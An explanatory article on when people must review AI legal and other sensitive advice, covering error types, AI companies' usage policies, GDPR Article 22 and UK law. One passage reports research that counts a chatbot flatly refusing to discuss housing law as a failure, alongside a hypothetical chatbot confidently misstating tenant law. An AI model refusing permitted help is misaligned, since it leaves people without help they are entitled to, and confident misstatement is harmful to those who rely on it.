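# Human review of AI advice on legal matters, projects and other sensitive topics

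## What does it mean to require human review of an AI output?

Human review of AI is a safeguard in which a person examines an AI system's output, such as a text, ranking or score, and can approve, change or reject it before anyone uses it. AI companies' usage policies, professional rules and some laws call for this review when an output bears on someone's rights, health or money. How much protection the review gives depends on who does it and whether it happens early enough to change anything.

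### One answer, three readers

Suppose that in late 2026 a private tenant in Leeds has gone a month without a working boiler. She asks a chatbot whether she can withhold the rent, and it says yes. It tells her that English law lets tenants stop paying when a landlord fails to make repairs, cites the 1971 case *Lee-Parker v Izzet* as authority, and adds that no court will evict her until she owes two months' rent. *Lee-Parker v Izzet* is a real case, but the answer misstates the law.

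The tenant reads the answer as permission to withhold rent and cancels her standing order. *Withholding rent for repairs*, a page that the English housing charity Shelter updated in May 2026, tells tenants to keep paying because a landlord can evict them for arrears even when the boiler is broken. Citizens Advice's *Withholding rent because repairs haven't been done* gives the same warning. Nothing in the chatbot's reply would prompt her to look at either page.

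A caseworker at an advice charity treats the same words as a draft. She knows that tenants have no general right to withhold rent, and she asks who the landlord is and whether he has served notice, because the eviction threshold depends on the answers. According to Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions* (2026), a court must order possession once the arrears reach a set level, and for private tenants who receive notice from 1 May 2026 that level rose from two months' rent to three. Social tenants stayed under the old rule, with a change planned for late 2026. A landlord can also seek possession over any amount of arrears on a separate ground, which leaves the judge some discretion.

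The answer gives a solicitor a lead and saves ten minutes of research, but a tenant who relied on it could lose her home. Shelter's *Tenant deducts from rent or offsets rent arrears because of disrepair*, a guide for advisers last updated in 2021, cites *Lee-Parker* for something much narrower than a right to stop paying. The tenant must report the defect, warn that she will do the work herself, send the landlord three estimates and allow him reasonable time at each stage. She then hires the cheapest contractor and asks the landlord for the money back. She may deduct the cost from future rent only if he refuses, and she then has a complete defence to eviction over those arrears. The solicitor might also ask a court to set damages for the disrepair against whatever the tenant owes.

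**Information** states a general rule or fact, and **advice** applies it to one person's or organisation's situation. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts' page *Legal advice vs. legal information* describes information as the court's rules and a person's options, and advice as strategy. American courts came to rely on this distinction because they had no better one. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, a retrospective in the journal *Judicature*, recounts that appellate judges had always declined to define the practice of law, which left court clerks with no definition to apply at the counter.

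Grammar is a poor guide to whether a sentence is general information or advice. Shelter's "You should not stop paying your rent" sounds like advice, but it addresses every tenant in England and doesn't consider anyone's individual circumstances. A statement of the general rule works as advice when it replies to a woman who has just described her own problem with her boiler and landlord. Which?, the consumer organisation, describes a UK government chatbot whose designers dealt with this by having it avoid direct legal or financial advice wherever the answer depends on the user's circumstances.

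A **recommendation** proposes a course of action, and a **decision** commits someone to it. "Stop paying until he fixes it" is a recommendation, and the tenant made the decision alone by cancelling the standing order. A **qualified reviewer** is a person with the training to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one. England's Legal Services Act 2007 lets anyone give legal advice, so a trained caseworker can qualify to review the answer to the tenant's question. In American states, according to NCSC, only a lawyer can give legal advice. The **intended context** of an output is the person, purpose, place and time for which the system produced it. If a tenant in Glasgow acts on a research note produced for a solicitor in England, the tenant is using it outside its intended context.

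### From supervised trainees to review gates

This kind of review is much older than AI. A supervising solicitor reads a trainee's letter before it goes out, a senior doctor countersigns a junior's notes, and a licensed engineer seals drawings that others prepared under the engineer's direction. Signing makes the senior person answerable for the work.

Citizens Advice has applied this pattern to AI with Caddy, a tool it developed with i.AI, the UK government's AI unit. *Building Caddy* (2025), published by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, describes the steps. A client asks an adviser a question, the adviser puts it to Caddy, Caddy drafts a response from trusted sources such as GOV.UK, and a supervisor reviews the draft. Stanford Law School describes the same arrangement as a junior helper working with a supervisor. According to the developers' documentation, *Introducing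 Caddy*, advisers see only the responses that a supervisor has approved. If the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead.

A required review step is a **review gate**, a point in a process that an output cannot pass until someone has reviewed it. An instruction to "always check the AI's answer" is weaker, because the adviser already has the unchecked answer on screen and could pass it on to a client waiting on the telephone.

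AI drafts sent for human review are often already good. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, tested AI-written letters that confirm to clients what an adviser has told them. Its *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that, in two pilots with more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send without edits, a further 47% needed two or three minutes of editing at most, and fewer than one in twelve needed more. An adviser who took part in the conversation is well placed to find those few, since anyone who wasn't there would find it hard to spot an omission.

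Reviewing AI output is only partly like supervising a trainee. A supervisor learns over months where a particular trainee tends to make mistakes, and a trainee who is unsure will often say so. An AI draft can be as fluent where it is wrong as where it is right, which removes a cue supervisors have long relied on to find errors.

### Forms of review

"Human oversight" can refer to very different arrangements. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "human-in-the-loop" for cases where a person approves each decision before anyone acts on it, and "human-on-the-loop" for real-time monitoring. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, the European Union's ethics guidelines add "human-in-command", meaning high-level supervision of the whole system. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, also uses "after-the-loop" for review once the system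 has acted, and warns that people who say "in the loop" often fail to define which loop they mean. With Caddy, for example, the supervisor is in the loop that produces the draft but is absent from the conversation in which the adviser explains it to the client.

**Approval of every item before use** is the only form of review that could have stopped the Leeds tenant from reading a wrong answer. It also takes the most work, because a reviewer must check every output.

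**Checking a sample** shows an organisation how often its system errs, but protects few individual users. If a service gives 1,000 answers a week and 20 contain a serious error, a reviewer who reads 50 at random will find one of the 20 on average. In about 35% of weeks, the reviewer will find none and might conclude that the answers are sound.

**Monitoring with power to intervene** means that someone watches the system as it runs and can correct or stop it. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reporting on a research seminar about oversight, describe the task as detecting malfunctions or violations of fundamental rights and stepping in. For example, a monitor might notice in May 2026 that a housing chatbot was still giving the old arrears threshold and have it fixed that afternoon, but tenants who had asked that morning would still have the wrong answer.

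**Appeal afterwards** lets a person contest an outcome. It suits decisions that an authority can reverse, such as a refused benefit, but it helps only people who realise that something went wrong. The tenant has nobody to appeal to, because she made the decision to stop paying herself. A later hearing may not repair the damage either. Shelter notes that once arrears reach the mandatory threshold, the court cannot take the reason for them into account.

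Rules also differ in how much they require of the reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight* (Ben Green, 2022) distinguishes between policies that restrict solely automated decisions, policies that emphasise human discretion, and policies that require meaningful human input, a distinction repeated in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025). A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything might satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions. **Meaningful review** requires a reviewer with the knowledge, time, information and authority to change the result. Even such a reviewer can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence.

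### What a reviewer looks for

Invented court cases have had most of the publicity. They are among the easier errors to catch, because a search for the case finds nothing, but that search won't reveal other errors.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication: invented content presented as fact | The answer cites a Court of Appeal ruling on broken boilers that no court ever gave. |
| A real source that does not support the claim | The answer cites *Lee-Parker v Izzet* for a general right to withhold rent. |
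| Wrong jurisdiction | The answer gives a tenant in Leeds the rule that applies in Massachusetts. |
| Wrong date | The answer applies the two-month threshold to a private landlord's notice from October 2026. |
| Missing fact | The answer states a threshold without asking who the landlord is. |
| Sound reasoning on a false premise | The tenant asks how to invest the rent that the broken boiler "cancelled", and gets a sensible savings plan for money she still owes. |

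Researchers have distinguished finer categories of citation error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) includes citations that combine the name of one real case with the volume reference of another, and citations of the right case at a page that does not support the point. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) gives two examples from a civil code of 1,260 articles. "Article 1300" does not exist, while Article 1062 exists but deals with joint marital property, not the joint debts for which a model cited it. A reviewer who knows how many articles the code has can reject the first citation, but must read Article 1062 to find the error in the second.

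Jurisdiction errors are easy to miss because the statement is true somewhere. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office tells tenants who cannot get repairs that they "may be able to withhold a portion of the rent" but should speak to a lawyer or legal services first. In the United Kingdom, Shelter Scotland's 2017 guidance for advisers, *Withholding rent*, allows for withholding only in very restricted circumstances and at serious risk.

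Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, bring most of these errors under one test. They define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the place, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds only if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal standing that the answer gives it. Their main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. An answer of "yes" can cite a real rule on appeal time limits, but the rule's next paragraph sets the limit at 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

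Taranukhin and Shwartz also count excessive caution as a failure. In one of their test questions, a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating asks how many days she has to file a claim. "You generally have 30 days" fails because no universal deadline exists. A flat refusal to discuss housing law fails too. In the answer they accept, the AI offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs and asks where the tenant lives and when she gave notice. The pilot shows that reviewers could apply the test, but it does not measure how often real systems fail it, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 sample answers by hand.

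### How capable AI is in late 2026

A long list of possible errors doesn't show that errors are common or that the human reviewer is always the better judge. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 to decide which state's law governed a claim over a car accident, a task that 61 US federal judges had attempted in an earlier experiment. One state capped the injured passenger's non-economic damages at $250,000, and the other would have allowed the full $750,000. The judges reached the legally correct result 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the newest models, reached it every time.

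Posner and Saran caution that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate discretion, because half of the scenarios used a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule. The task also included a complete file, with findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the full text of the sources they cited, whereas the Leeds tenant supplied one sentence. A model that applies the law correctly to a complete file can still mislead her if it doesn't prompt her to say who her landlord is.

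Longer work is harder to get entirely right. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the best plain model in an independent evaluation met about 83% of the individual criteria on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, while on another test, LegalReasonBench, no model met every criterion on any matter. These results are compatible, because a model with an independent 83% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a reviewer should still expect mostly sound work with something wrong in it. The most serious errors, such as invented citations, are now unusual. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, a test of legal citation that includes Claude Opus 5, found them to be "rare overall, but serious when they occur".

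Unreviewed AI help can also turn out well. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a south London man who faced a rent rise of £17.92 a month. He looked up comparable rents himself, had an AI model draft his case, and took it to a tribunal, which cut his existing rent by about $279 a month. The government's *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act* (2025) explains that a tribunal can no longer set a rent above what the landlord asked for, so a bad draft would have cost him at most the increase he already faced. The tenant in Leeds is risking her home on a worse answer from the same technology.

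## Which kinds of AI advice should a person approve before use?

Both tenants asked an AI system about rent, but only the one in Leeds stood to lose her home. The subject of a request therefore doesn't reliably show whether someone should approve the output before use. Five other considerations distinguish the two cases better: how serious and how reversible the harm from an error would be, whether the output is tailored to one person, whether the reader can check it, whether the law requires a licence to give such advice, and how many people one error would affect.

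### Five considerations

A wrong telephone number wastes a few minutes of a client's time, but wrong advice about arrears can lose her the tenancy, and she is unlikely to get it back once another household has moved in. How easily a mistake can be reversed matters separately from how severe it is. Even when a decision can be reversed, some of its effects may be permanent. A council can repay a wrongly refused benefit months later, but a claimant without savings may have fallen behind on her rent by then.

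The tenant has to work out for herself whether a general page about arrears applies to her. With a tailored answer she doesn't have to, so she has less reason to look further. Tailoring also makes approval more work because every answer is new, whereas a charity can approve a general page once and leave it online until the law changes.

The Leeds answer is more dangerous for the tenant than for a solicitor, because a solicitor can check the case it cites and the tenant has no practical way to do so.

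Legislatures tend to license work where mistakes are serious and clients cannot judge quality, so a licence requirement is a convenient proxy for the other considerations. AI companies have a further reason to like this proxy, since someone else has already decided which work needs a licence. But the rules vary by jurisdiction, for example between England and the American states.

It is easy to overlook how many people a piece of advice will reach. An adviser who misremembers the arrears threshold misleads one client, but the same mistake in a template letter to 4,000 tenants misleads all of them. Reading the template takes no longer than reading a single letter, so review takes the least time per recipient when many people will receive the same text.

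### What legal experts would let a chatbot do

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to draw such criteria from practitioners. In August 2023 they held seven online workshops with 20 legal experts, nearly all in the United States: twelve attorneys, four law teachers, three students and a researcher. The team had collected 33 realistic requests from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and from one member's legal practice, covering matters such as family law, criminal procedure, housing and employment.

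Each workshop used 20 of these requests and seven possible chatbot responses, which ranged from a content warning or a refusal to a recommended course of action. Participants picked two to four requests, noted which response they would allow and why, then discussed their choices for about half an hour. Nobody chose a content warning alone, and few chose a recommended action. Most votes went to responses in between, which gave relevant information or helped the person work through the question.

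Cheong and colleagues distilled 25 considerations from the reasons participants gave and grouped them by whether they concerned the user, the question, the AI system, or the effects on the user and other people. Several match the criteria above, including the stakes, the missing facts and the user's legal sophistication. Another, the user's ability to act on advice without a professional, is not among those criteria. A participant pointed out that a patient usually needs a professional to carry out a treatment, while someone with legal advice can dismiss an employee or file a complaint at once. The Leeds tenant also needed nobody's help to cancel her standing order, so no professional had a later chance to catch the mistake.

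Participants also raised confidentiality, which a reviewer cannot restore after a user has shared information with a chatbot. These conversations generally lack the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer, and an opponent may be able to obtain them through a court.

Participants suggested that a chatbot should give information rather than opinions, so it should not judge the user's own case, recommend steps, predict who will win, or weigh costs against benefits. It could state that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but it should not tell a man who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking whether he had committed the offence. Participants disagreed more about follow-up questions. Many wanted a chatbot to ask for missing facts, as a lawyer does at a first meeting, but one objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them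 would start to "make the AI become your lawyer".

A policy writer can use the study's 25 considerations as a checklist, but the study does not establish how any of them should change a response. The participants' preferences may also change, since those who used AI more were more open to tailored answers, and all of them were judging the systems of 2023. OpenAI's grant programme supported the project, and no clients took part. In *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, Hagan (2024) asked members of the public what they wanted from such tools, to balance the views of lawyers and officials. In *PolicyPad* (2025), 22 experts, 12 in law and 10 in mental health, worked in small groups to write policies for AI models. The legal groups used cases from the study that produced the 25 considerations.

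### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes several of these considerations mandatory for anyone who uses its Claude models. ConductAtlas' archive page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which captured the text on 21 October 2026, gives its effective date as 12 November 2026. The policy lists eleven "High-risk Areas".

| Area | Recommendations that need review |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising a person on their rights, liability or a specific matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
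| Medical | Diagnosing; recommending or changing a treatment; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Recommending specific investments to a person; advising on their taxes or preparing their return |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or setting the terms of a loan; producing a credit score for that purpose |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, deciding claims or coverage, cancelling a policy |
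| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications to rent or buy; ending a tenancy; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Screening or ranking candidates; hiring, promoting, evaluating or disciplining; setting hours or pay |
| Education and credentials | Deciding admissions; grading exams that determine them; granting professional licences; finding misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list; deciding eligibility for care or ending it |
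| Public benefits and services | Deciding eligibility or amounts, including suspension |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding or recommending the outcome of a civil case; determining immigration or citizenship status |

The first three areas mostly concern advice that a person might follow, and the other eight concern decisions that someone else makes about a person. Criminal justice is not among them because Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or suggest decisions in that area, even with human review.

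In each area, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone delivers it to an individual who might rely on it or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying work. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. The policy doesn't set a minimum review time or specify what information the reviewer must have, so a supervisor who skims a draft without the client's file could plausibly claim to comply.

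When an organisation gives someone advice or makes a decision about them based on such a recommendation, it must also tell them clearly that AI helped to produce it, but it need not name the model. Machinery that acts without human approval has its own rules, chiefly that a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it.

The duty to review does not cover general information or internal drafting, research and summarising. A charity may therefore publish an AI-written explanation of the arrears rules without review, as long as the text does not apply them to a reader's circumstances. Caddy's drafts may also go to a supervisor unchecked, but a person must review the advice before it reaches the client.

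Explaining advice a qualified person has already given is also exempt. An AI can put a letter from a tenant's solicitor into plainer English, but suggesting that the tenant do something else would be a new recommendation. The other exclusions are wellness content, carrying out a decision a person has made, applying a fixed formula without judgement, and business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual.

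The policy also waives review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual. Where the law allows, an organisation may skip review when it pays an insurance claim, approves cover for care that a clinician has ordered, admits someone to a healthcare programme, or grants or continues a public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions do not qualify.

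The reasoning is that a claimant who gets everything she asked for has little to appeal and gains from a quick answer. But it is hard to know that a decision is wholly favourable before anyone has checked it. Suppose the rules entitle a claimant to £390 a month, but an AI system misses a dependent child and awards her £310. The agency's records would show a grant, and she may not know that she is £80 short. An overpayment can hurt her too, if the agency later asks for the money back. The waiver is safest where the amount is fixed or set by a tested formula.

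### From subject areas to specific acts

Anthropic introduced its high-risk requirements in 2024. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explained that some decisions made with the company's products could have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, sorted uses mainly by subject. Its seven areas included anything "related to legal interpretation", as well as automatically generated journalism, which the present list omits. A "qualified professional in that field" had to review advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. Anthropic encouraged, but did not require, review of other content in those areas.

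In August 2025, as more businesses adopted Claude, Anthropic narrowed the requirements. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), from 15 September they applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. This rule was clear enough for a chatbot but confusing for a hiring tool, because a software firm sells the tool to an employer and the rejected applicant never sees its ranking. The 2025 clause, as ConductAtlas preserves it, also covered subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", which seems to include decisions about the applicant.

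The 2026 text drops the consumer-facing test. It now names ranking candidates as an act that needs review, whoever sees the list. It also changes the reviewer from a qualified professional to a qualified person, which suits places such as England, where much competent advice comes from people without a professional title.

### OpenAI's wording and the ban that never was

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The same clause forbids any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials. Another clause prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, employment, insurance, law, medicine and migration. It covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other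 steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services.

The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025. It barred customers from using OpenAI's products for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The clause did not specify who was providing advice to whom. A hurried reader could conclude that it banned a tenant from asking ChatGPT about her rent, because she would be using the product and ChatGPT would be providing the advice.

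Many people misread OpenAI's policy as a complete ban on legal and medical advice. *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* (Kang, 2025) opened by reporting that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide any such advice, omitting the exception for professional involvement. *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that some lawyers celebrated the supposed ban, although ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked.

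OpenAI told CTV News that the restriction was not new, and the outlet found that the January 2025 terms already restricted "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice". PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* traces the story to a single report by the outlet Nexta and points to screenshots of similar terms from March. A printout dated 3 October shows that OpenAI published the October text more than three weeks before it took effect.

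The 2026 wording removes the ambiguity by specifying that it restricts people who build or offer tools for others, but it may also have opened a gap. An unlicensed adviser in Ohio who pastes ChatGPT's answer into an email to a client is providing tailored legal advice, which the 2025 clause covered, but she isn't really building or offering an AI tool. Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to review that email. OpenAI broadened its second clause, however, from high-stakes "decisions" to "actions", which suits AI agents that can file a form or send a payment themselves.

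Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a reviewer check its own chatbot's answers before a member of the public sees them. OpenAI's licence clause does not cover people who seek advice for themselves. Anthropic's text does not explicitly exempt them, but its duties to review, deliver and disclose make sense only when one person passes advice to another. The Leeds tenant could therefore have received her answer from either company's app without anyone breaking these rules.

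The policies are also contracts, which a company enforces by restricting a customer's access. They do not compensate anyone who relied on unreviewed advice. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, read the 2025 terms as an attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

### Google and Microsoft regulate decisions

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision if they have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains such as employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare. The rule doesn't cover advice, because the person who receives it makes the decision, or favourable decisions, because they cause no detriment.

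Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, last updated in April 2025, bases its requirement for human oversight on consequences rather than a list of subjects. Customers may not let an application make decisions or take actions without appropriate human oversight if the application may have a consequential impact, good or bad, on an individual's legal or financial position, life opportunities, employment opportunities or human rights, or may cause physical or psychological harm. Systems that act with little human intervention also need controls that let people monitor them and step in, especially before sensitive or irreversible actions. Of the four companies' rules on recommendations and decisions, only Microsoft's mention irreversibility, and none use the number of people affected as a test.

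"Supervision" and "oversight" are looser than Anthropic's requirement that a person review each recommendation before use. Someone who monitors a dashboard of a thousand decisions might satisfy Google's wording but not Anthropic's. Whether this would satisfy a statute on automated decisions is a separate question.

### Six requests under two policies

Applying the Anthropic and OpenAI texts to ordinary requests shows how the texts differ. The classifications below are based only on their wording, and either company could interpret its terms differently.

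| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A charity's chatbot tells a tenant in Leeds whether she may withhold rent | Qualified review and disclosure | No licensed professional needed in England; one needed in an American state |
| A purchasing manager asks for a summary of a supplier's contract | No review | No review |
| A council's system refuses a claimant housing benefit | Qualified review and disclosure | Human review |
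| The same system grants the benefit in full | No review, but disclosure still applies | Human review |
| An employer's system ranks job applicants and rejects the bottom half | Qualified review and disclosure | Human review before the rejections |
| A company's board receives a recommendation to cancel a project | No review | No review |

Whether OpenAI's clause covers the tenant's case depends on local licensing law, so the same chatbot can need a lawyer's involvement in Boston but not in Leeds, although a wrong answer could lead to eviction in either city. Anthropic's rule applies in both. The rules also differ in what they require. OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" might mean that a lawyer approves each answer, or only that a lawyer helped to design the tool and checks a sample, whereas Anthropic's wording does not leave this open.

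The contract summary does not need a person's approval because it stays inside the company and advises no individual. If an adviser used the same summary to tell a freelance designer what she owed the supplier, it would count as legal advice to an individual under Anthropic's policy.

The companies' rules differ most on full grants. OpenAI's rule has no exemption for favourable decisions, and a housing benefit award plainly affects a person's access to an essential service, so a person would have to review it. The reviewer would catch the £310 award that should have been £390, but every claimant would have to wait for the review. Anthropic waives review for full awards, which gets claimants their money sooner but relies on the system to recognise a full award.

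When an AI ranks job applicants, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies require a person to review the ranking before anyone is rejected. Under OpenAI's terms, any employee could do the review. Anthropic requires a reviewer who is able to evaluate the ranking, and applicants must be told that AI was involved.

### When the advice is for an organisation

Neither policy requires review of the recommendation to cancel a project, because the rules protect individuals. Anthropic excludes business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. Even its legal area covers only advice to "an individual", so a company can ask about its own liability without a lawyer reviewing the answer. OpenAI's action clause protects "a person's" interests. Google refers to individual rights, and Microsoft refers to the impact on any individual.

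Suppose a housing association plans to replace 300 old boilers. An AI system compares the programme with other uses of the money and recommends cancelling it because it mistook a total cost for an annual one. The board accepts the recommendation, and 300 households face another winter with boilers that may fail. The error is serious, affects many people and may be hard to reverse once the association has released the contractor. A mistake in one tenant's benefit claim would do far less damage, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI would require a person to review a refusal of that claim.

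The board's vote ensures that humans made the decision, which is the aim of rules against automated decisions. It does not solve the problem, because a company can require a person to decide without requiring anyone to examine the output. It is possible that nobody on the board checked the cost figure, and none of these policies required anyone to do so.

Small changes can bring such a recommendation under the rules. If it named the employees who should lose their jobs, it would fall under Anthropic's employment area. If it gave a client a structural judgement that the law reserves to licensed engineers, OpenAI's licence clause could apply to the tool. OpenAI's rule on actions might also apply if an agent cancelled the contracts itself and tenants lost an essential service as a result.

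Anthropic's rules for models that control industrial equipment cover faults that could injure members of the public, including "diffuse or indirect harms" such as food poisoning. The company has no equivalent rules for recommendations that could harm people nobody can identify in advance.

The case for exempting organisations from review is stronger for large companies than for small charities. Many organisations have lawyers, accountants and engineers on staff, and a purchasing manager can check the contract if a summary looks odd. But if a village charity asks whether it can get out of its lease, its three trustees may be no better able to check the answer than the Leeds tenant was.

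### How long should the list be?

The case for broader coverage starts with how chatbots respond when people ask them directly for legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models released since 2023 and argues that AI companies have redrawn the boundary of legal practice by adjusting their models to refuse less often. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots failed to draw out relevant facts and sometimes gave dangerous advice. They warned that people who followed it could lose their homes or face deportation, though the review did not track what happened to users. The findings still show a weakness in the existing lists, which regulate organisations that pass on AI advice but leave out direct conversations with chatbots, where the reader is least likely to notice a missing fact.

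One argument for a shorter list is that requiring approval can leave people without an answer. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Government, expected OpenAI's 2025 terms to hurt mainly people who represent themselves in court, since they would go on using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway. A rule that required a professional to approve every answer would leave some of them with no help. A longer list also takes up more of reviewers' time. If a charity's supervisors had to approve every general explanation of the arrears rules, they would have less time for a client with a hearing that week.

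Lawyers also have a stake in the answer, as the celebrations over the supposed ban suggest. Their warnings may still be right, but their stake is a reason to give weight to work such as Hagan's, which asked the people who need the help.

The two sides are partly arguing about different outputs. Much of the burden of a long list comes from covering whole subjects, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did with anything related to legal interpretation. Its later move towards specific acts means a charity can publish general information without review but still needs a reviewer for advice about an eviction. The case for extending the current lists is strongest for organisations. A requirement that applied when a recommendation could do serious, hard-to-reverse harm to many people would cover the 300 boilers but not the purchasing manager's summary.

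## What does the law count as a real review?

General laws on automated decisions bind organisations whichever AI model they use, unlike an AI company's terms, which bind only its customers. Under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy regulations, the special rules for automated decisions do not apply if an organisation can show real human involvement. This gives organisations a motive to describe a mere signature as a review. The EU's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies cover certain systems whether or not a person checks the output, and they require human oversight of those systems.

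### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds public bodies as well as companies. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards that then apply normally include a right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome.

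Much depends on the word "solely", which the regulation does not define. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's impact on privacy.

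The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients chose whether to lend.

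The CJEU disagreed. It held that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the agency needs one of the three exceptions to do it lawfully. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, applicants could not get an explanation from either the bank or SCHUFA. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it would not have made a decision.

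The ruling makes it risky to rely on a person at the end of the process who nearly always follows the machine. The court did not set a threshold for how often is too often. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it didn't have to, because it took its account of how banks use the scores from the referring court. A bank that refuses 60% of low scorers after reading their applications might well be treated differently. The case also involved two separate organisations. When one agency runs the system and employs the reviewer, it can explain the output itself, so the argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker, although the court's broad reading of "decision" could still apply.

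Breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for damage. Each member state decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, separately from those that amended the AI Act. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped the Commission's attempt to weaken Article 22. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus Third Compromise text* (2026), keeps the right but comments that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their position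 in October. The existing text remains the law, as Parliament still has to settle its own position, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expects in February.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's circumstances or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what does or does not count.

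The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The old approach now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation can use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest.

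The penalty for a breach can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can seek compensation. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. In the meantime, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, advises that review should be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, recommends documenting how human review works.

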